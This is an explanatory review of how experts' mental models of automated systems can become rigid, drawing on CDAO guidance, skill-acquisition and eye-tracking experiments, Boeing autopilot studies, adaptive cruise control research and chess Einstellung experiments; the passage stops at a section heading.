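# Cognitive inflexibility and confirmation bias in experts' mental models of automated systems

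## What a mental model of an automated system is, and why experts' models raise concern

A mental model of an automated system is what a person believes about how the system works. The person uses it to infer what the system is doing and to predict what it will do next. People who run the same system for years tend to build detailed models, which help them pick out the few readings that matter and ignore the rest.

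In April 2024 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued guidance for military test planners on evaluating how people work with AI-enabled systems. CDAO (2024) announced it publicly that May as one of four AI evaluation frameworks. CDAO argued that well-developed mental models let operators use relevant information and ignore the rest, but that experts' models can become rigid. An expert with a rigid model may not notice when it is wrong or out of date. CDAO makes this point within a single page and reports no experiment to support it.

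### Mental models, operators and experts

The usual definition of a mental model comes from Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, a review of how engineers and psychologists had used the term. They defined a mental model as whatever enables a person to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. Rouse and Morris worried that this definition was too broad. If a mental model is everything a person knows about a system, research on mental models can only conclude that people have to know something to do their jobs. They conceded that they had not fully removed this problem. The term is still loose four decades later. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use it interchangeably with related ideas such as "folk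 theories" and study it with methods that rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

Prediction is the most useful part of the definition for a claim about rigidity, because an observer can check it. An operator's model is wrong wherever the system does not do what the operator expects. It is rigid if the operator keeps the same expectation after seeing evidence that should have changed it. Many wrong models are not rigid. A newcomer, for example, may badly misunderstand a system and correct the mistake within days.

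An operator is a person who supervises, directs or acts on the output of an automated system, such as a pilot using an autopilot or an analyst reading the labels that software attaches to video. Operators need to know more than how the system works. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, who run a plant from its control room. The researchers initially defined a mental model as an understanding of how something works. Their interviews and observations led them to add how the system fails, what workarounds exist and where people get confused. These additions matter particularly for experts, because a person can understand normal operation well without understanding how the system fails.

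An expert is a person with long, successful experience in a domain, but that person may have little experience with a particular automated system. A captain, for example, may have twenty years in the cockpit but only two months on a new autopilot. How people gain their experience can also matter. Rouse and Morris review a 1982 experiment in which Kessel and Wickens trained some people by having them control a system by hand and others by having them monitor it under automatic control. Both groups then monitored the automatic system. The people with manual training did clearly better, although they could no longer feel the control stick, and Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two kinds of training had produced different mental models that drew on different information. The participants were trainees, so the result is not evidence about experts, but it suggests that hours on the job are a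 crude measure of what someone has learned.

### Why a useful model is incomplete

Nobody could run a refinery or an aircraft while holding its full engineering description in mind. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) write in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* that people building a mental model simplify the system as far as they can while giving up as little performance as possible. People may also keep several models of the same system at different levels of detail and use whichever is detailed enough for the task. A mental model can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. Andrews and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, who noticed people pressing the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than necessary. Their mental model of the calculator was wrong, but the error only added a few keystrokes.

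Rouse and Morris cite four studies in which researchers inferred people's mental models of a system from their control actions or predictions. In all four, the inferred model differed systematically from the true model of the system. Andrews and colleagues later presented these studies as attempts to characterise experts' models. But Rouse and Morris describe the participants only as subjects doing control and prediction tasks, so it is safer to apply the finding to people in general.

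A mental model should therefore be judged by how well it predicts what happens in the cases that matter to the operator. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) count an understanding of a system's limits and boundary conditions as part of a good model. At those boundaries, a simplification that was harmless elsewhere can become harmful. Sanchez and colleagues give a current example. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control software should leave out. A user who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files may inadvertently send sensitive data to an outside company. This belief is no more mistaken than the one about the calculator, but acting on it can do much more harm.

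AI systems make this kind of simplification riskier, because a rule of thumb that works for people may not carry over. People expect a colleague who does difficult work well to manage easy work too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because they answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled with some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in an image. An operator who predicts errors from how hard a task seems will look for them in the wrong places. Mismatched expectations can also harm joint work. In a 2025 study of decision-making in a team of humans and an AI, Narayanan and Feigh found that joint performance fell when the two sides' mental models were incompatible.

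### A classifier that always answers

CDAO illustrates a faulty mental model with a video classifier, a program that labels what appears in footage. The classifier always returns its best guess, but the operator believes it can also return "I don't know".

Many classifiers compute a score for each label on a fixed list, with the scores adding up to 1, and return the label with the highest score. They therefore return a label even when every score is low. With ten labels, "truck" can have the highest score at barely above 0.10 if the other nine are slightly lower. An operator who knows this will take "truck" to mean only that truck scored higher than the other labels. The operator in CDAO's example takes it to mean that the classifier recognised a truck, because they assume it would otherwise have returned "I don't know".

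As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose that 80 of every 100 clips are clear and 20 are murky, and that the classifier is right on 95% of the clear clips and 30% of the murky ones. It gets 76 clear clips and 6 murky ones right, 82 in all. The operator assumes that the classifier gives murky clips no label, and so expects about 95% of the labels it does give to be right. Murky clips account for 14 of the 18 errors.

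Long experience may not correct the mistake. Under either belief, the operator would expect clear footage to get a label that is usually right, so most of the working day gives no reason to prefer one belief to the other. Murky clips could show which belief is right, but only if somebody later finds out what was in them and tells the operator. Another clue is that the operator has never seen "I don't know" in several thousand clips, which is odd if the classifier can return it. The operator could conclude either that no such output exists or that the classifier is exceptionally good.

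An operator who draws the flattering conclusion may be showing confirmation bias, which is seeking, noticing or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes. Cognitive inflexibility is the failure to change an interpretation or method when the situation calls for another. The two often occur together, but not always. An operator who never learns the truth about murky clips may keep the old interpretation without having treated any evidence unfairly. Someone who does favour agreeable evidence may still change their mind once they have seen enough contrary evidence. CDAO's example, as it stands, shows only a false belief, not bias or inflexibility, and a beginner could hold that belief as easily as an expert. The claim that experts' models become rigid needs evidence about whether experts keep such beliefs when the facts contradict them.

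A rigid mental model can also lead to too little reliance. Suppose the developers later add an "I don't know" output. An operator who correctly learned that the old version always guessed, and who still discounts every label from murky footage, now relies on the classifier too little.

### Problems that look similar

Operators misuse automation for several reasons that have little to do with a rigid mental model, and the resulting errors can look the same to an observer as errors caused by one.

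Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system's output, even against contrary information. An operator with a correct mental model can still show it. For example, they may know that a classifier always guesses and see on a second screen that a vehicle is a bus, but log it as a truck because the classifier labelled it one. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that automation bias produces errors of omission, where people miss something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. Some of its causes lie outside the operator's mind. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has one case study on users' idiosyncrasies, about Tesla's Autopilot, and another on technical design, about the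 different philosophies behind Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

Complacency means checking too little. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who is busy on the radio and lets fifty labels pass without looking at the footage is complacent, even if they understand the classifier well. The operator in CDAO's example, by contrast, might study every clip carefully and still misread what a label means.

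Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. This makes experts' errors harder to interpret. When an experienced operator follows a bad recommendation, a rigid mental model may explain the error, but a novice might have done the same. Researchers cannot tell whether a rigid model was the cause without knowing what the expert expected the system to do.

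Trust is an attitude, whereas a mental model is a set of beliefs about how something works. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) adopts a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals. Too much or too little trust can harm the work, and people who distrust a tool may refuse it or work around it regardless of how well it performs. An operator with an accurate mental model may still trust a tool too little. For example, an operator might predict exactly which clips the classifier will get wrong, yet refuse to use it on the easy ones because the last such tool embarrassed the whole unit. Another operator may trust the classifier to the right degree overall, expecting 82 correct labels in 100, but have no idea which 18 to doubt.

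Poor situation awareness is the hardest of these to distinguish from a bad mental model. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the present situation, whereas a mental model is held in long-term memory and carries over from one situation to the next. The difference is clearest with modes, which are settings that determine how an automated system responds to inputs. Suppose the video system has a night mode, in which the classifier uses infrared images and often mistakes buses for trucks. An operator who knows about this weakness but has not noticed that the system switched to night mode has poor situation awareness. A colleague who has noticed the switch but believes that night labels are as dependable as day labels has a faulty mental model. The two depend on each other, though. Andrews and colleagues describe situation awareness as the product of perception, working memory and the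 mental models that people need to draw inferences from what they perceive, so the colleague will probably misjudge the situation too, despite having seen everything on the display.

### How a good model could become a rigid one

The concern about experts rests on a proposed causal sequence of four steps. First, operators learn through practice which information they can do without and stop attending to it. This filtering accounts for most of their speed and does no harm in routine work. Second, they fixate on a familiar interpretation, which comes to mind at once and keeps them from considering others. For example, an analyst who has seen a thousand trucks on a certain road reads the next blurred shape as a truck. Third, they use evidence in a biased way, looking for support for the interpretation and explaining away evidence against it. Finally, they fail to update their mental model even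 though the system, or their own record of errors, has given them good reason to revise it.

This account is coherent, but one step does not necessarily lead to the next. An operator may ignore much of the available information and still pay attention when something seems wrong, or may fixate on a wrong interpretation for a minute and drop it at the first contrary sign. Much of the evidence for the separate steps also comes from chess players, laboratory tasks and accident investigations, so at each step it remains unclear whether the same thing happens to experts who operate automation.

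Researchers disagree even about how quickly mental models ordinarily change. Andrews and colleagues describe them as slow to evolve and report two views of how they change. Some researchers think that models develop gradually, with faster change possible in less experienced operators, which would fit CDAO's concern about experts. Others think that models change in spurts, and only when a new model is available to replace the old one. If the second view is right, an operator could watch the classifier mislabel buses every night for months and keep trusting the night labels until somebody explained about the infrared.

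## How experience narrows what operators look at and remember

Filtering, the first step in the proposed sequence from a good mental model to a rigid one, can affect what operators look at and remember. An operator may stop looking at part of a display because it has never mattered, or may forget a condition in a rule because it has always been met. Most experiments on looking used students and strings of letters, while most of the evidence on forgotten conditions comes from airline pilots.

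### Learning what to skip

Information reduction is learning through practice to stop processing information that seems irrelevant to the task. Older theories of skill held that practice makes people carry out the steps of a task more efficiently or combine them better. Haider and Frensch (1996) argued in *The Role of Information Reduction in Skill Acquisition* that people also get faster with practice because they process less information.

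Haider and Frensch showed participants strings such as "M [4] R S T" and asked them to judge whether each one followed the alphabet. The digit gives the number of letters to skip. This string is correct because four letters (N, O, P and Q) lie between M and R, and S and T then follow in order. They put mistakes only in the opening group of letter, digit and letter, so participants could ignore the remaining letters and still judge every string correctly.

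Haider and Frensch could detect the skipping from response times because the strings varied in length. Checking every letter takes longer when the string is longer, whereas checking only the opening group does not. With practice, participants came to process only the part that mattered, and they seemed to ignore the rest of the string regardless of which letters it contained.

Response times cannot show whether people stop looking at the extra letters or still look but stop checking them. In a follow-up, *Eye movement during skill acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1999) recorded where participants looked. The results suggested that people ignored the redundant letters at the level of perception, before any judgement about their meaning. This is more worrying in an operator than dismissing a gauge after reading it, because an operator who dismissed a reading might still remember it when trouble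 starts, which is impossible if they never looked.

In *Once and for all*, Gaschler, Marewski and Frensch (2015) later tested whether people notice when the ignored part begins to matter. They gave 19 Berlin students a version of the task with strings such as "C D E F G 4 L", in which the redundant letters came first. They told participants to check the whole string because errors could occur anywhere, and to answer as fast as possible while keeping mistakes below 10%. During four blocks of practice, errors appeared only in the final letter-digit-letter group ("G 4 L" in this example). In a fifth block, without warning, some errors appeared among the letters that had been safe to skip. Of the 16 students whose data the researchers kept, 11 missed more than 90% of these errors.

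The students stopped checking the whole string after less than an hour, despite an explicit instruction to check all of it. However, their errors do not show that they were rigid, because Gaschler and colleagues switched off the error tone for these trials and the students got no sign that the task had changed. They might have gone back to checking the whole string after a single tone.

### One decision for every case

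Gaschler and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people start skipping item by item, as their memory of each item grows stronger, or notice a regularity and decide to rely on it for everything, including items they have never seen. Consider an analyst who checks the time stamp on video clips. If skipping develops item by item, the analyst might stop checking the stamp on a familiar camera but still check it on a new one. If it comes from a single decision, the analyst would skip the stamp on the new camera from its first day.

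To separate the two views, the researchers showed some strings three times in each block and others once, and kept adding new ones. An eye tracker measured how long participants looked at the redundant letters. That time fell at the same rate for frequent, infrequent and new strings. After some practice, participants often looked first at the part of the string that mattered, and there was no sign that they used their last glances to check the rest.

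Gaschler and colleagues also compared two learning curves. The traditional one is a power function:

T = A + B × N^(−C)

Here T is the time spent on the redundant letters, N is the amount of practice, A is the level where the time settles, B is how far above that level it starts, and C is the rate of learning. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. When the researchers fitted the curve to each student's data, the fit was usually better if N counted all the strings seen so far than if it counted only earlier sightings of the same string. The reverse was true for only two of the 16 students.

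The alternative was a step function, in which T stays constant until a particular trial and then drops, often to near zero. The step fitted better than the power curve for 11 of the 16 students, although its average advantage was just short of statistical significance. In a harder test, the researchers fitted both curves to one string and used them to predict looking times for another. The average error was about 108 milliseconds for the step and 117 for the power curve.

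These results are strong evidence that people began skipping the redundant letters for all strings together. They are weaker evidence that the change was sudden, since only some students showed a clear break and many kept glancing at the redundant letter next to the important group. Haider and Frensch had concluded in 1996 that the skipping develops gradually, but averages can make abrupt individual changes look gradual. If ten people each stop looking abruptly, one at trial 40, the next at trial 80 and so on, their average looking time declines smoothly.

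A second experiment ruled out the possibility that people had only learned which part of the screen to avoid. Twenty-one students judged whether the number of letters scattered at random over a screen was odd or even. Unknown to them, every display with more than four letters had the same answer. Most students stopped counting these displays and gave that answer, and they began doing so at about the same time for familiar and new letters. When the regularity ended, 12 of the 21 made errors on at least 90% of the altered trials. Four students never seemed to use the shortcut. In interviews afterwards, all but one student could state the regularity correctly, which suggests that they used it knowingly.

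If skipping is a decision, people should be able to reverse it. Haider and Frensch (1999) tested the influence of task instructions in *Information reduction during skill acquisition*, and Gaschler and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people start or stop skipping depending on how much the instructions stress speed. An operator who skips a reading may therefore be responding to pressure to work quickly, and could still check it if a supervisor asked.

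All of this evidence comes from students who did an artificial task for about an hour. Gaschler and colleagues point to similar behaviour elsewhere. Lee and Anderson, for example, traced much of people's improvement in an air traffic control task to strategies that required fewer glances, such as no longer checking the queue or the weather. But operators of real systems, unlike the students in the letter task, have colleagues and checklists that prompt them to look again, and their errors can do far more harm than a wrong key press.

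### Why a display that seldom changes loses attention

Operators do not usually abandon a display altogether, as the students abandoned the redundant letters. They look at it less often. In the early 2000s the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a model called SEEV, which predicts how people divide their attention among displays. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common form of the model is:

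P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the likelihood that a person attends to area A. S is the area's salience, or how strongly it catches the eye. EF is the effort of looking there, which grows with the distance the eyes or head must move. EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects new information to appear there. V is value, or how much the information matters to the person's tasks. The lowercase letters are weights for the four factors. The sum is a score that researchers compare across areas to predict each area's share of attention.

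Experience acts mainly through expectancy. A pilot learns that the airspeed reading changes constantly, while the mode annunciation, the short label that shows which automatic mode is active, may stay the same for an hour. As an invented example, suppose all the weights are 1 and each display has a salience and effort of 1, so they cancel out. Airspeed scores 4 for expectancy and 4 for value, a total of 8. A newcomer who expects frequent mode changes gives the annunciation 3 for expectancy and 4 for value, a total of 7. If these are the only two displays, the annunciation gets 7/15 of the newcomer's attention, or 47%. After years of quiet flights, its expectancy falls to 0.5, which lowers its total to 4.5 and its share to 36%, although the pilot still considers it just as important.

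Some versions of the model multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, which makes the loss much larger. In the same example, the annunciation's share would fall from 43% to 11%. When the two are multiplied, an important display that almost never changes gets almost no attention.

This way of dividing attention is sensible because looking at an unchanged label takes time that the pilot could spend on a reading that has changed. The drawback is that when the label does change, the pilot may not look at it for several minutes. Designers try to compensate for low expectancy by making changes more salient, but that does not always work. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported Boeing research in which pilots failed to detect 30–40% of changes in mode annunciations, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new one.

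Expectancy also depends on what operators know and remember about the system, which therefore helps determine what they see. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is about to change mode can look at the annunciation at the right moment, even if it rarely changes, while one who does not know that a change is possible has no reason to look.

### How conditions drop out of a rule

In rule simplification, a mental model loses conditions that rarely matter in routine use. Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, developed the idea to explain why skilled pilots had surprising gaps in their knowledge of the Boeing 737's autopilot. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) wrote out the 44 rules by which four of the autopilot's modes switch on and off, and estimated that a pilot would need to know well over a hundred rules for the whole aircraft.

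Javaux first tried to predict the gaps in pilots' knowledge from each rule's logical complexity, measured as the average number of conditions a pilot must check to know whether the rule applies. One rule applies only if three conditions are all true. If each is equally likely to be true or false, the pilot always checks the first condition, checks the second condition half the time and checks the third a quarter of the time, for an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 checks. Javaux concluded that this measure could not explain what pilots fail to know. It assumes that every condition is equally likely to be true or false, but many are true on nearly every flight.

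The explanation Javaux preferred starts from how often a pilot uses a rule and how often a particular condition is true when the pilot uses it. A pilot who rarely uses a rule has only a weak memory of it and may forget it altogether. If the condition is nearly always true when the pilot uses the rule, the pilot tends to remember the rule without that condition.

The mode that holds the aircraft at its current altitude is a simple example. It switches on when the pilot presses a button, unless the autopilot is already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use this mode several times on a normal flight, almost always away from the glideslope. If a pilot has pressed the button 1,000 times, twice while on the glideslope, the simplified rule "press the button and the aircraft levels off" has been right 998 times. Javaux reports that in the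 exceptional case, the pilot presses the button repeatedly and nothing changes.

Pilots may also fill gaps by borrowing rules from similar modes. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it nears the altitude the pilot has selected. Pilots can save memory by storing this as one general rule. They go wrong when they extend it to the go-around mode, which the aircraft uses to climb away from an abandoned landing. In that mode, the autopilot levels off only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, is in a suitable position. Go-arounds are rare and both conditions are usually met, so pilots have little chance to learn the exception. If either condition is not met, the aircraft climbs past the altitude where the pilot expects it to level off.

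In this case, narrowed attention and narrowed memory can contribute to the same error. A red light warns of an unsuitable stabiliser position, but it is steady and sits at the edge of the pilot's vision during a phase of flight when most pilots concentrate on a single display. Pilots who have forgotten the condition have no reason to look for the light, and those who do notice it may not know how it relates to levelling off.

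### The aborted take-off on the Boeing 737

The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically, shows how a rule that is safe in training can fail elsewhere. During take-off on the Boeing 737, it moves the thrust levers forward until the engines reach take-off power. Once the aircraft passes 64 knots, the autothrottle holds the setting and stops moving the levers. If the pilot then aborts the take-off and pulls the levers back to idle, the autothrottle disengages and the pilot controls the thrust manually.

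Below 64 knots, pulling the levers back does not disengage the autothrottle. It still commands take-off power, so if the pilot lets go of the levers, they move forward again while he or she is trying to stop. The correct procedure is to disconnect the autothrottle first and then pull the levers back.

The full rule is therefore "pulling the levers back gives manual control if the speed is above 64 knots". Javaux notes that simulator training usually covers aborts at high speed, because those are the most dangerous. The speed condition is met in all these exercises, so a pilot could practise the procedure for years with the simplified rule "pulling the levers back gives manual control". Javaux uses this case to show how the right action can depend on context and explains rule simplification with other examples, but rule simplification fits this case just as well.

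Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whose results Javaux set out to explain, had tested pilots on this point in an experiment published in 1994. They put 20 airline pilots through a simulated 737 flight of about an hour. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their 737 training and had no hours in such cockpits, but averaged more than 5,000 hours in other aircraft. Just before take-off, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them realised they had left it out when asked about it directly. Only four pilots disconnected it at once, and one of them did not know why it was necessary.

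Another task closely matched Javaux's altitude-hold example. Sarter and Woods asked the pilots how they would leave the approach mode after the aircraft had captured the glideslope. Five of the 20 thought they could do so by selecting another vertical mode, such as altitude hold, which is what a pilot would expect after forgetting the glideslope condition.

This agreement supports Javaux's account less than it seems to, because Javaux built the account to explain these results. Javaux reports that it also predicted some difficulties nobody had previously mentioned, which instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed. But the estimates of how often each condition is true also came from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew ordinary routes. Javaux called the results preliminary and planned experiments to test them.

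Sarter and Woods also found a major difference between experienced pilots and those still in training on only three tasks, and the aborted take-off was not one of them. Pilots who had barely begun to fly the 737 therefore seem to have had much the same gap in their knowledge as experienced pilots. They could not have forgotten the speed condition through years of routine use. More probably, they had never learned it or had carried over a habit from other aircraft.

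The experienced pilots did better on all three tasks where the groups differed. One task tested a rule that Javaux identifies as easy to forget because pilots seldom see it at work. If a pilot commands too steep a climb, the autopilot changes mode by itself to protect the aircraft's speed. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots could say what would happen, compared with none of the six pilots in training. Rare use may have weakened the experienced pilots' memory of this rule, but they had still learned more about it than they had forgotten.

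Javaux's mechanisms are consistent with these results, since operators may learn a simplified rule from the start. Rare conditions are hard to learn as well as easy to forget, and a test given on a single day cannot show whether an expert forgot a condition or never knew it. The concern that experts' models become rigid also depends on long use making the gap wider or harder to close.

### Where experienced 747 pilots looked

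Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of twenty experienced pilots as they flew an automated aircraft, the Boeing 747-400, in a simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the study's design. The ten captains and ten first officers came from two US airlines and flew only the 747-400 in their jobs. During the one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the researchers changed clearances so that pilots had to reset the automation, and at several points made the mode annunciation show something that did not fit the situation. After the flight, they tested what each pilot knew about the modes.

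The pilots watched basic readings such as airspeed and altitude much more than the annunciations. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. SEEV predicts this pattern for a display that seldom changes.

Some pilots also failed to act on a display they had looked at. In one event, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would hold its cruising altitude and keep it from starting its planned descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was active before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the annunciation of the wrong mode and did nothing about it, and seven apparently did not look at it.

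The seven behaved much like the students who skipped the redundant letters. The nine need a different explanation, because they did look at the label. They may not have taken in what it said, which eye tracking cannot rule out, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. This suggests a gap in their mental models that looking more often would not have closed.

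The study shows that experienced operators of a real system miss mode changes and misunderstand modes. It cannot show that experience was the cause, because it had no novices for comparison. Beginners might have missed just as much, or more. Mumaw and Billman cite a 1997 study by Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer in which the more experienced pilots were better at looking at the instruments relevant to their task, so practice can improve a pilot's choice of where to look.

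Mumaw blamed the gaps partly on how pilots learn. Training for a new automated aircraft covered only the basics, and airlines expected pilots to pick up the rest on the job, without a teacher and with little feedback about what the automation was doing. Mumaw thought pilots tended to learn a limited set of procedures without a framework for reasoning about the system. Such pilots can fly routine trips successfully for years, and each trip gives them more reason to think they know enough.

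### Limits that drivers never met

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to find out whether a mental model loses conditions over time. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems did this in a 2013 study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their 51 participants drove the same 56-kilometre motorway route in a simulator three times within six weeks. Before the first drive, one group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised one that left out its problems, and a third read one that included problems that would not occur.

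The participants' beliefs moved towards what they experienced on the road. Those who had not read about the real problems learned about them when they encountered them. Limits that participants had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

Some of this forgetting was an improvement, since the third group had read about problems that did not exist. But a driver cannot easily tell a false warning from a true one about a rare event, because both describe something the driver has not yet experienced. A driver who discards warnings that experience never confirms will therefore lose some true ones along with the false ones.

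Beggiato, Krems and two colleagues followed this up on real roads in 2015. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control received full information about the system, then drove a set route ten times over about two months. Most of the learning happened by about the fifth drive. Again, limits that the drivers did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models, although this time the system really had those limits.

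These two studies are the most direct evidence that a condition can fade from a person's mental model while they use the system successfully. However, the participants were beginners in their first weeks, and neither study can separate the effect of uneventful driving from ordinary forgetting of something read weeks earlier. A group that read the description but did not drive would help to distinguish the two.

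Longer use can also improve operators' understanding of a system. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for the first six months of ownership. The owners' understanding improved, but not to the level of people who had received thorough training. The owners had learned from the situations they met, and six months of ordinary driving had not included every situation the training covered.

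## Whether experts are less flexible than novices

Psychologists have mostly studied fixation, the second step in the proposed sequence, as the Einstellung effect, or mental set, in which a familiar answer blocks the discovery of a better one. Experts could be inflexible in two senses: they might do worse than they would without the familiar answer in mind, or they might do worse than novices on the same task. Chess experiments give strong evidence that a familiar answer can greatly reduce experts' ability. The evidence that experts fall below novices is much weaker, and some of it comes from tasks outside the experts' actual expertise.

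### Luchins's water jugs

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to imagine measuring out water with three jugs of different sizes. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

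Luchins first gave participants five problems that a single method solved. The same method solved the next two problems, but they also had a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the method above works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3. More than 80% of participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it. Only 5% failed it in a control group that skipped the first five problems.

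Participants in the experiment practised on only five problems, so it does not show what years of practice would do. Psychologists had reasons to expect experts to be either more or less flexible than novices. According to some theories of skill, practice makes a response automatic and therefore hard to stop, which suggests that experts should be more rigid. According to some theories of expertise, practice teaches people to recognise ever finer patterns and to link each one to its own response. Experts should then be harder to mislead, because they notice the detail that distinguishes a case from the usual one.

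### A chess position with two solutions

The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted the jug problems to chess in 1990. After four problems with the same well-known solution, 10 of 12 players missed two shorter solutions in the next position. The players then practised one of the shorter solutions. When they saw the position again, they found the solution they had practised and still missed the other, so the practice had replaced one fixation with another. But Saariluoma had not tested whether the players could find the shorter solutions when the familiar one was unavailable, so some of them might not have known the idea.

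*Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) added that test. The researchers showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest win, thinking aloud and with no time limit. One solution took five moves and used the smothered mate, a famous sequence that young players learn early, in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

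Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a second version of the position. In this version, one black bishop stood on a different square, where it prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move mate. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second version.

Chess players earn ratings from their results against each other. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above average. The table shows how many players at each level found the three-move mate.

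| Players | Standard deviations above average | Familiar mate available | Familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

Every strong player who missed the shorter mate found it once the familiar smothered mate was gone, so they had the knowledge they needed. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, and those who succeeded took between 7 and 10, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. The players who failed already had an answer that worked, and they had no sign from the position that they should keep looking.

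The researchers estimated the size of the effect by comparing stronger players who saw the familiar mate with weaker players who did not. International Masters did about as well as Class A players, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters as badly as Class C players. In each pair, the stronger players were three standard deviations above the weaker ones, a gap so large that the stronger player almost never loses a game.

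The estimate is rough because the groups were small. The 18% for Masters is two players out of 11, and the 13% for Class B is one out of eight. Two groups that both score zero may also differ in ability. But a second experiment, with 36 other experts and four new positions, gave a similar gap. When the familiar move was available, 92% of International Masters and Grand Masters, 69% of Masters and 35% of Candidate Masters found the best move. When it was not, 91% of Class A players, 66% of Class B and 47% of Class C did.

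### Why stronger players suffered less

The second experiment also confirmed that the effect weakens with skill. Each drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the best move by a factor of 1.82. On one position, the estimated chance of finding it was 87% for a player rated 2500, 67% at 2300 and 37% at 2100.

Some of the strongest players saw the best move at once, before the familiar one could interfere. When Bilalić and colleagues excluded those cases, stronger players still found the best move more often. On the three positions where anyone saw it immediately, the International Masters and Grand Masters who missed it at first went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

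Players below Candidate Master did no better when a familiar solution was available. The researchers gave several of them the smothered-mate position, and all missed the short mate. In the second experiment, every expert found the best move in a fifth, easier position, while fewer than half of the Class C players did. Chess experts therefore perform well below their own best when a familiar solution is available, but no worse than novices.

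Bilalić and colleagues attribute the strongest players' advantage to their knowledge. A Grand Master has seen the rarer solution more often, or remembers it in more detail, so it comes to mind in the few seconds before the search ends. On this account, flexibility may just be knowing the alternative well enough, rather than a separate talent that only some experts have.

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to make the players' knowledge more equal by recruiting 12 specialists in one opening. They showed the players three positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, because the opponent could bring a knight to a key defensive square. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop stayed where it was in the second, but the knight could no longer reach its defensive square in time, so the plan worked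 again. Four of the five Grand Masters solved this position. The other eight players, including the fifth Grand Master, did not, and most of them thought of the plan but rejected it.

Those players acted on the rule "the plan fails when the bishop is there" and overlooked the condition about the knight, much as airline pilots can forget a condition that is nearly always true. As a result, the players rejected a plan that had started to work. An operator makes the same kind of mistake by continuing to distrust a classifier after its developers have fixed it.

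Experts also underestimate the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 strong players both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked them how others would do. The players guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short mate, but only 18% and 0% did. An experienced reviewer who already knows what went wrong may similarly find it hard to believe that a competent colleague missed it.

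### Where the players were looking

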